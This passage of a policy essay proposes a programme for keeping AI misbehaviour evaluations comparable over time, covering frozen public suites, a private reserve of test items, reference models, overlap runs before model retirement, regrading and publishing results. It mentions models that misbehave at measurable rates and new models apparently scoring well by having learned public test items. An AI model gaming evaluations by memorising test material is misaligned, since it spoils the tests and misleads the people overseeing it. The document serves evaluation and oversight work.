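1. Freeze a public suite. Its designers publish the items, harness, grading instructions and a control set that people have graded, and give any edited version a new name. Anthropic's open-source audit tool, Petri, has numbered versions, and the NAEP school survey has long kept a separate trend test alongside its changing main one.

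2. Keep an unpublished reserve. The designers write these items at the same time and to the same specification as the public ones, then divide them into batches. With 2,000 items in five batches, each batch of 400 measures a rate near 20% to within about 4 points. Testers use one batch a year and treat it as exposed afterwards, because the companies whose models they test can log the requests. If a new model does much better on the public items than on the reserve, and older models don't, it has probably learned the public ones. Anthropic keeps most of its own audit scenarios private, but an independent body would have to hold this reserve.

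3. Choose a few reference models. At least two should be open-weight models, which no company can withdraw, and the rest should be closed models from different developers. They should misbehave at clearly different rates, since linking works poorly when every anchor behaves alike. Testers run all of them on each new batch and each new test. The continued access to Claude Opus 3 is the best precedent among closed models, although Anthropic didn't set it up for this purpose.

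4. Run an overlap period before any retirement. Once a developer announces a retirement date, testers run the departing model on every current test, and its successor on every old test that the departing model took. Anthropic's usual 60 days' notice is ample for a run that takes two days. Anthropic and Gray Swan's round with both attackers is a partial precedent, as are METR's runs of early models on its new tasks. A firm commitment to do this before every retirement would be new.

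5. Grade twice when the grader changes. Testers have both the old and the new grader judge the same saved transcripts, then publish the two sets of results. They have to do this before the old grader is itself retired. Pozzobon and colleagues did the equivalent for toxicity scores, and Zhang and Yang did it for AI judges.

6. Publish every result. Testers announce the schedule in advance and release all scores and transcripts, including saturated tests, failed runs and results that make a new model look worse. For harmful content, they can give full transcripts only to approved researchers. Stanford already publishes item-level results for HELM, and Li and colleagues released their agents' transcripts with the judges' verdicts.

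If every company withdrew access to its closed models, testers could still use the open-weight reference models to link new tests to old ones, though only for models that behave like them. The reserve of test items is harder to protect, because running a batch on a closed model means sending the items to its developer. A program that tests ten companies' models therefore exposes each batch to ten developers in its first year. It would help if the developers promised not to train on the items, but outsiders would have trouble checking whether they kept that promise.

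At $2,000 a run, testing ten new models and five reference models once a year would cost about $30,000 in computing. Salaries for two or three engineers would add far more, but the total would still be small for a government institute or a large foundation. A group that already has a test suite could start before the rest of the program is ready. In early December 2026, it could still run that suite on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 and save every transcript before all three models are retired in January. At the same price per run, this would cost about $6,000.
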